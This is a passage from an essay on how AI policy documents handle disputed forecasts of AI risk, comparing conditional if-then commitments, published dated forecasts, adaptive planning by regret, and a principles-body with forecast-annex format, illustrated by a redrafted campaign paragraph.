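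The answer format can matter even more. In a 2023 survey by the institute, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when the question asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds and listed examples such as being struck by lightning. Two groups could therefore appear to disagree by a factor of 750,000 because they were asked the question differently.

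### Where the two sides were closer

The 2023 participants also forecast a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: human extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a very large fall in human well-being. These are their median forecasts that at least one will happen.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
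| Any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

(Medians for separate periods needn't add up to the median for the whole.)

Before 2100, the gap between the concerned and sceptical forecasts is 27 percentage points, wider than the 20-point gap on existential catastrophe. But the concerned forecast is less than five times the sceptical one, compared with over 150 times for existential catastrophe. Over a thousand years, the gap shrinks to ten points. Both sides thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2045 and 2450.

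Members of both groups could honestly sign a joint statement that AI may do severe and lasting harm to humanity. If the drafters add "by 2100", or replace "severe and lasting harm" with "extinction", they commit signatories to the claims the two groups disagree about most. However, the undated statement gives little reason to act soon. A sceptic who expects most of the danger after 2100 could sign it and still oppose an expensive law this year. Nobody will be able to check a thousand-year forecast in time to learn from it, either.

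One sceptic went further and thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, because both numbers "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". The actual median forecasts for deaths on that scale were 1% and 32%. By the cost-loss rule, the sceptic is right about cheap measures such as testing, but wrong about any measure whose decision threshold lies between the two forecasts. The study didn't ask the other participants which policies they would support.

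Late in 2025 *AI 2027* looked for agreement with *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that expects AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, and the two sides published a joint list of what they all believed. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until it becomes far more capable than it was then, and that it would stop being one if such capable AI arrived soon. They also agreed that nobody had solved the alignment problem, and that transparency and auditing are worthwhile. Both sides could endorse the first two points without giving up their views of when powerful AI would arrive, because both points are conditional. The list doesn't show that talking changed anyone's mind, as they may have agreed on most of it beforehand.

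Scientists who try this kind of collaboration in other fields don't often convert each other either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed people who had worked with a scholarly opponent and found that about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Several in the last group had learned under which conditions each side's theory held, which is a useful result. The AI study was similarly useful because it showed that the two sides disagreed mainly about timing and what counts as good evidence, and hardly at all about economic growth or testing laws. But it barely brought them closer to agreement. After 2030, it will be easier to judge whether cruxes can do so if the institute asks the same 22 people for new forecasts and compares these with what they said they would believe.

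## Should AI policy documents commit to forecasts?

People who can't agree on a forecast may still have to write a law or a safety policy together. They could leave forecasts out and commit only to conditional principles. They could build their case on dates and probabilities, so that readers know what they expect and can hold them to it. Or they could publish both separately, so that a reader can reject the forecast and still accept the principle.

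### Conditional principles only

Holden Karnofsky promoted if-then commitments partly because people could adopt them without agreeing on when dangerous capabilities will appear. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, made a similar case during the debate over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to write and keep such commitments. It called the approach "worldview-agnostic" because the rules cost companies little unless those capabilities appear.

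A conditional principle also holds even if the forecast date is wrong. For example, the principle "If a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the public should not have easy access to that help" is equally reasonable whenever such a model arrives.

Some people also want advocates to stop staking their reputations on timelines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for over twenty years, wrote in a forum discussion he started, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), that the title of *AI 2027* was "sacrificing credibility come 2027 on the altar of pretending to be a prophet". Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had objected before the launch. Kokotajlo had argued for a while for the title "What Superintelligence Looks Like".

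We can't yet tell whether Yudkowsky was right about the damage. 2027 begins in less than four weeks, and the scenario's current forecast is that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive that year. Another commenter argued that the title hardly mattered, because nobody will hold it against the scenario if AI no longer looks like a normal technology by the end of 2027, and "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped if it still does. That is a good reason not to worry about which year to choose, but it doesn't show that a title needs a year.

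Yudkowsky hasn't entirely avoided dates. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030, and in 2022 he tweeted that parents conceiving then "may have a fair chance" of seeing their child reach kindergarten. One participant in the discussion took these to imply a median forecast of 2028 to 2030. People who refuse to forecast usually still have expectations, and their audience will try to infer them.

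Conditional principles have other weaknesses. Drafters can make the condition too vague for anyone to tell whether it has been met, and a company can rewrite it before it is met, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy. Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment suggested an escape clause that would let a developer stop keeping its commitments if a rival that hadn't made them was close to building more capable models. A company can reasonably want that protection, but if every company has the same clause, a single reckless rival frees all of them to drop their commitments.

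Some harms may also occur without ever meeting the conditions meant to trigger a response. Karnofsky granted that if-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than risks that build up through small incidents. If people gradually hand over more decisions to AI until they can't take them back, there may be no single event that triggers a commitment.

The most serious objection is that a conditional principle gives no reason to act now. A legislator could agree that companies should need a licence once AI can do most AI research, and still work on housing this year instead. Transformer answered that if legislators wait for a company to cross a tripwire and then take 24 months to pass a law, the law may come too late. This is a good argument, but it relies on a forecast that the danger could arrive within about two years of the tripwire. It also assumes that the tripwire isn't decades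 away, since a legislator who was sure it was could wait.

Arguing for urgency therefore requires some forecast, but it can be a modest one. A commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* predicted that effective altruists, many of whom work on AI risk, would lose some credibility by expecting AGI too soon. The commenter added that even a 10% chance that current methods lead to AGI would be more than enough to justify their work. An advocate who gives a 10% chance is saying the event probably won't happen, so critics have less to hold against them if it doesn't.

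### Committing to forecasts

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed with Yudkowsky about the title. He argued that people who believe powerful AI is very close should say so "loudly and publicly", so that others can treat the problem as urgent and so that the forecasters "stand corrected" if they are wrong.

Budgets are a more practical reason to forecast. Suppose a government wants an office to license powerful AI models, and the office needs 18 months to hire and train its staff. If the government starts in January 2027, the office will be ready in mid-2028. If it waits a year, that becomes mid-2029. A forecast of when AI will be doing most AI research could help the government decide when to start.

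| | Chance by mid-2028 | Chance by mid-2029 | Added risk from waiting a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast forecaster | 30% | 75% | 45 points |
| Slow forecaster | 2% | 5% | 3 points |

Let the cost of opening the office a year early be 1, and the loss from opening it too late be L. The fast forecaster should want to start now if 0.45 × L is greater than 1, that is, if L is above 2.2. The slow forecaster should want to start now only if L is above 33. They may both believe that the office should exist before AI does most AI research, but a finance minister can't work out from that principle which year's budget to put it in.

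A published forecast also lets other people find its mistakes. A blogger called titotal criticized the timeline model behind *AI 2027* in detail. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Mowshowitz thanked him and noted that Kokotajlo and Lifland had since moved their dates back a little. He added that nobody could examine most claims about AI this closely, because anyone who tried would very quickly reach "I made it up".

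Published forecasts are also useful as evidence later, because people don't have to argue from memory about what was predicted. Yudkowsky started his discussion because he believed that Open Philanthropy had funded the wrong work after relying on timelines that were too long. He could cite a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, which gave a median date of 2050 for AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. Defenders could cite the same report's forecast of $1 billion training runs in 2025, whereas superforecasters in 2022 thought the largest run of 2024 would cost only $35 million.

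By contrast, warnings of disaster that give no date are hard to dispute. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that the AI safety community has no standard argument for critics to answer. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a financial interest in dismissing the warnings. But their complaint that the warnings are unfalsifiable would be much weaker if more people who warn about AI published forecasts that could turn out to be wrong.

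Drafters who leave forecasts out may still be relying on them without saying so. In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote that estimating the probability of AGI risk "is not meaningful", because there is no past data to calibrate it. A year later they said they expected people to outperform the best AIs at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They could reply that there is more historical evidence about how technologies spread than about extinction. But the 50-year forecast is still bold, and their policy advice would be very different without it. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, presents its thesis as a description of today's AI, a prediction and a prescription. A reader who rejects the prediction has to work out which prescriptions still apply.

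The main objection to publishing forecasts is that many forecasters gain by exaggerating, since companies need investors and campaigners need attention. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) argues that AI researchers and the media make unfounded claims about what AI can do and how close AGI is. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence in public comments to American regulators, calls experts "issue advocates" when they support a particular policy and offer evidence that narrows the choice of solutions. A forecast can narrow that choice very effectively, because anyone who accepts that powerful AI will arrive in 2027 is likely to reject policies that take three years to work.

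Scoring forecasts slightly discourages exaggeration. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose a campaigner privately thinks an event has a 30% chance but publishes 60%. The expected score is 0.3 × 0.16 + 0.7 × 0.36, or 0.30. Publishing 30% would give 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.21. The campaigner therefore expects a worse score from exaggerating, but only if someone scores the forecast. Even then, the campaigner may care much more about a better headline today than about a worse score in 2029.

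People who want regulation soon have an incentive to make the danger seem close, and those who want to delay it have the opposite incentive. Ideally, people with no stake in the policy would write the forecast, but few people know enough about frontier AI without working in the industry or campaigning about it. Forecasters should at least disclose their interests.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

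Public forecasts can also affect the outcomes they predict. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described how a false rumour that a bank is failing can lead depositors to withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Some people worry that short AI timelines work the same way. A participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalled that about two people whom Open Philanthropy trusted on AI gave a private talk in 2018. The speakers took short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality, because they feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous. A critic in *AI 2027 response followup* objected that *AI 2027* treats AI research as a race and examines how OpenAI could win it, which is also how OpenAI pitches itself to investors.

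Published forecasts could plausibly encourage AI companies to race, but there is little evidence that they do. The companies also have commercial reasons to race, and nobody has measured how much forecasts add. A document without dates can encourage racing too. The principle "Democracies must build powerful AI first" probably does so more than a cautious probability estimate. Secrecy also has a drawback, because outsiders couldn't challenge the timelines that the speakers in 2018 kept to themselves.

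Publishing a forecast can also make it inaccurate, because people may take precautions in response. Suppose a catastrophe would have a 20% chance if nobody published a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast leads to precautions that lower the real chance by 0.6 points. If a forecaster publishes 20%, the real chance falls to 20 − 0.6 × 20, or 8%, and the forecast is now too high. The only forecast that stays accurate after people react is 12.5%, the solution to f = 20 − 0.6f.

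The same method works for self-fulfilling forecasts. If powerful AI by 2030 would have a 40% chance without a forecast, and each percentage point in the published forecast attracts enough investment to add 0.2 points to that chance, then an accurate forecast f satisfies f = 40 + 0.2f, so f is 50%. Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that an accurate public forecast of this kind exists as long as people's reactions don't jump as the forecast changes.

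Nobody knows the real multipliers for AI, though, and a forecaster who adjusted for them would be tempted to publish whichever number had the best effects. Publishing two probabilities is simpler, for example 60% if governments don't restrict automated AI research and 25% if they do. If governments then restrict it and the event doesn't happen, critics can't fairly cite the 60% as a failed forecast.

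### Policies for several futures

Perhaps drafters can avoid choosing a forecast by looking for policies that work reasonably well in many futures. Planners use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations in which people don't know, or can't agree on, how the world works or how likely different futures are. Under adaptive planning, they begin with actions that are useful in most futures and write down what would make each action inadequate. They then choose signs to monitor and decide in advance how to respond to them. London's flood plan, published in 2012, takes this approach. If the sea rises faster than expected, planners can start the larger projects sooner.

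Policymakers can choose between policies without assigning probabilities by comparing regrets. A policy's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best policy for that future. Suppose a government can wait, prepare (by auditing companies and training a small licensing staff), or license every large model now. The invented numbers below show each policy's total loss, which is its cost plus the harm it fails to prevent, with the regret in brackets.

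| Policy | AI progresses fast | AI progresses slowly | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 (80) | 0 (0) | 80 |
| Prepare | 35 (15) | 5 (5) | 15 |
| License now | 20 (0) | 30 (30) | 30 |

"Prepare" has the smallest worst-case regret, although it isn't the best policy in either future. Forecasts still matter at the extremes. If p is the chance of fast progress, waiting has an expected loss of 100p, preparing 5 + 30p, and licensing 30 − 10p. Preparing is best when p is between about 7% and 62.5%. Two people who put p at 10% and 60% can therefore support the same policy, while someone who puts it at 80% should want licences now. These results also depend on the chosen loss figures, which a critic could reject.

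In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), 17 researchers and executives called for a blueprint that maps conditions, such as a specific model capability or a demonstrated harm, to candidate policy responses. They also thought that "highly committal" policies should wait for strong evidence.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) calls the proposal's four milestones "unworkably vague". The first was a taxonomy of risks, but a detailed one already existed, so it was unclear whether researchers had reached the milestone.

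Casper and colleagues' larger objection was that demanding strong evidence before regulating can stop governments from collecting it. Companies know most about their own systems and have little reason to publish bad news. Past successes are also weak evidence about rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions and exploded on the tenth, but even a shuttle with a 10% chance of failing on each flight would have a 39% chance of completing nine. Casper and colleagues therefore want governments to start with rules that help people identify and study risks. These rules fit adaptive planning well, since someone has to look for signs of a problem before a government can respond to them.

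*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, counted predictions as well as observed harm as evidence. It also warned that the opportunity to set good rules early would not last. This standard is better than waiting for harm, but it still requires someone to make the predictions.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for relying more on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. A hospital with working backups will cope better with a cyberattack whether a person, a weak AI or a very powerful one is behind it. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) propose a resilience agenda for American critical infrastructure because operators are adopting AI faster than anyone can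 manage the risks. This claim is about the present, so a power company can act on it without taking a view on superintelligence.

The broader case for resilience contains forecasts, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so keeping them out of the wrong hands won't be enough. They also expect the pace of change in society to depend more on people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the second forecast. It predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years, and will end up capable enough to overcome the obstacles that Kapoor and Narayanan rely on. If that happens, a hospital's backups won't help much. Buying them would still have been worthwhile, because they would be useful if it didn't happen, unless the government had neglected other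 precautions because of them.

Kapoor and Narayanan explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and the one in *AI 2027*. Policies that suit every forecast are therefore likely to be fairly modest. A pause or a crash programme helps a great deal in some futures and does real damage in others, so its supporters have to argue about which future is likely.

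### Principles in the body, forecasts in an annex

Drafters can also put their principles and requests in the body of a document and their forecasts in a dated annex. The annex would give probabilities, name the forecasters, state the resolution criteria, set a review date and list which requests depend on the forecasts. Medical panels that use GRADE similarly rate the evidence separately from their advice, and Roulston and Smith advise publishing probabilities and leaving the decision to others. Google DeepMind's 2025 research plan comes close to this format because it lists its assumptions, though it gives few probabilities.

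*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) shows how separating commitments from forecasts can help. Three people who co-wrote *AI 2027* and two who expect much slower change published it in the magazine Asterisk in November 2025. They made some predictions together and then recommended policies "regardless of the particular AI timeline". They opposed giving current AIs autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They supported independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, and wanted governments to watch for rapid AI progress that companies keep secret.

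The predictions have become outdated much faster than the policies. All five expected that AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but the AI Futures Project has since moved its forecasts much earlier. The five also wrote that AIs would probably not be able to discover new science independently by early 2029, which looks doubtful now that AI has solved major open problems in mathematics. Neither change is a reason to drop the audits or the whistleblower protections. However, this is only one example, and the policies were broad enough to be easy to keep.

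The obvious objection is that even if a document separates principles from forecasts, headlines will merge them. *AI 2027* became known for the date in its title despite its authors' caveats. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) included it, noting that the title "suggested a clear takeaway". Newspapers reported the IPCC's conditional finding as a 12-year deadline, and the label "business as usual" made RCP8.5 sound like a forecast.

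Drafters can't prevent this, but they can make it less likely by keeping years out of the title and press release, and by writing one short sentence for journalists to quote that gives the probability and what the group would want even if the event didn't happen. If a newspaper ignores that sentence, the group can at least point to it later, as Hausfather and Peters did when scientists retired RCP8.5.

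Few people read annexes, so an annex could also become a place to hide awkward assumptions. The main text therefore has to identify which requests depend on the forecast. Principles and forecasts can never be completely separated, because a principle that includes a number, such as a licensing threshold, already reflects someone's expectations.

### One paragraph, redrafted

Suppose a campaign group publishes this invented paragraph on 1 January 2027:

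> By the end of 2028, AI will be doing most AI research and people will have lost control of it. We must not let machines decide humanity's future. Parliament must therefore pass a licensing law this year, before it is too late.

Many people who reject the date would accept the value in the middle sentence. But the word "therefore" makes the law depend on the date as well as the value. "Most AI research" could mean most of the code, the experiments or the ideas. "Before it is too late" is another forecast. The group also doesn't say what a company would have to do to get a licence.

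Here is a separable version of the body:

> People should be able to understand and stop any AI system that is building more capable AI. Parliament should pass a law this year requiring independent auditors to measure, from January 2028, how much of each leading company's AI research is done by AI. If AI completes more than half of a company's research tasks without human help, the company should need a licence to train a more capable model. To get the licence, it should have to show that its staff can monitor the AI's work and stop it. We would want this law even if we thought AI was twenty years from reaching that threshold, because the audits are cheap and the licence rule costs little until it applies. Parliament should also start hiring staff for a licensing office in July 2027, but this request depends on the forecast in our annex.

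And here is the annex:

> **Forecast of 1 January 2027.** If governments do not restrict automated AI research, we think there is a 60% chance that AI will complete more than half of the research tasks at one or more leading companies without human help by 31 December 2028. Our four forecasters, named below with their financial interests, gave 35%, 55%, 70% and 80%. Each quarter, the auditors will draw 200 research tasks at random from each company. The share of those tasks that AI completed without human help will decide the result, whatever the company reports. If there are no audits, we will call the forecast unresolved. We will publish a new forecast every January. If we come to think that AI has less than a 20% chance of reaching this level by the end of 2030, we will withdraw our request for the office but not for the law.

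Suppose Parliament follows each version as far as its recommendations are clear, and AI develops in one of three ways.

| Future | Original paragraph | Separable version |
|---|---|---|
| Faster: AI passes the halfway mark in February 2028 | The group looks right, but the law may not say what a licence requires | The licence rule applies, but the office isn't ready until January 2029 |
| Slower: AI does 15% of the tasks at the end of 2028 | The forecast fails, and so does the stated reason for the law | The forecast gets a poor score, the law keeps its stated reason, and the group reviews its request for the office |
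| Ambiguous: a company reports 70% at the end of 2028, but auditors find 47% | Both sides say they were right | The forecast fails under rules that the group fixed in advance |

The separable version does best if progress is slow. The 60% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.36, worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast, and the group has to admit it. But opponents of the law can't use the missed date against the group's request, because the request never depended on that date.

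The separable version also has a serious fault if progress is fast. If hiring starts in July 2027 and takes 18 months, the office opens about 11 months after the licence rule first applies. Companies would need a licence that nobody could issue, and would press the government to waive the rule. The group planned for the end of 2028, even though a 60% chance by then implies a substantial chance of an earlier date. It should have published the date by which it saw a 10% chance and asked for the office to open by that date, or asked Parliament to make companies wait until the office opens.

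If the result is ambiguous, the resolution criteria determine how the forecast is scored, but the underlying question remains open. With 200 tasks, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so the true share could be from 40% to 54%. The company could also object that the auditors counted a task as a failure whenever a person had approved an expense. The group would still avoid the kind of argument that followed Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code.

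The original paragraph's big advantage is that people might be more likely to read it, since it is far shorter than the redraft and much more alarming. If progress is fast, a blunt warning that gets a flawed law through Parliament could do more good than a careful one that nobody notices. No experiment has compared the two versions, and a campaigner who thinks the danger is two years away could reasonably choose the blunt one.

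Some of the choices in the redraft have experimental support, while others are only judgment.

| Drafting choice | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Give a probability, not just a word like "unlikely" | Experiments, though words did better when a low-probability forecast looked right |
| Admit doubt before the outcome | Experiments, mostly with invented vaccines |
| Explain beforehand that the advice may change | One experiment, which didn't test for lasting effects |
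| Fix the resolution criteria in advance | Judgment, based on disputes over vague predictions |
| Move the forecasts to an annex | Judgment |
| Say which requests would survive a failed forecast | Judgment, plus the climate example |
| Name the forecasters and their interests | Judgment |
| Publish each forecaster's estimate | Judgment, with weak evidence against it |

Publishing each estimate may slightly reduce the group's credibility by showing that its experts disagree, but a reader who sees only "60%" would not know that one of the four forecasters thought the event would probably not happen.
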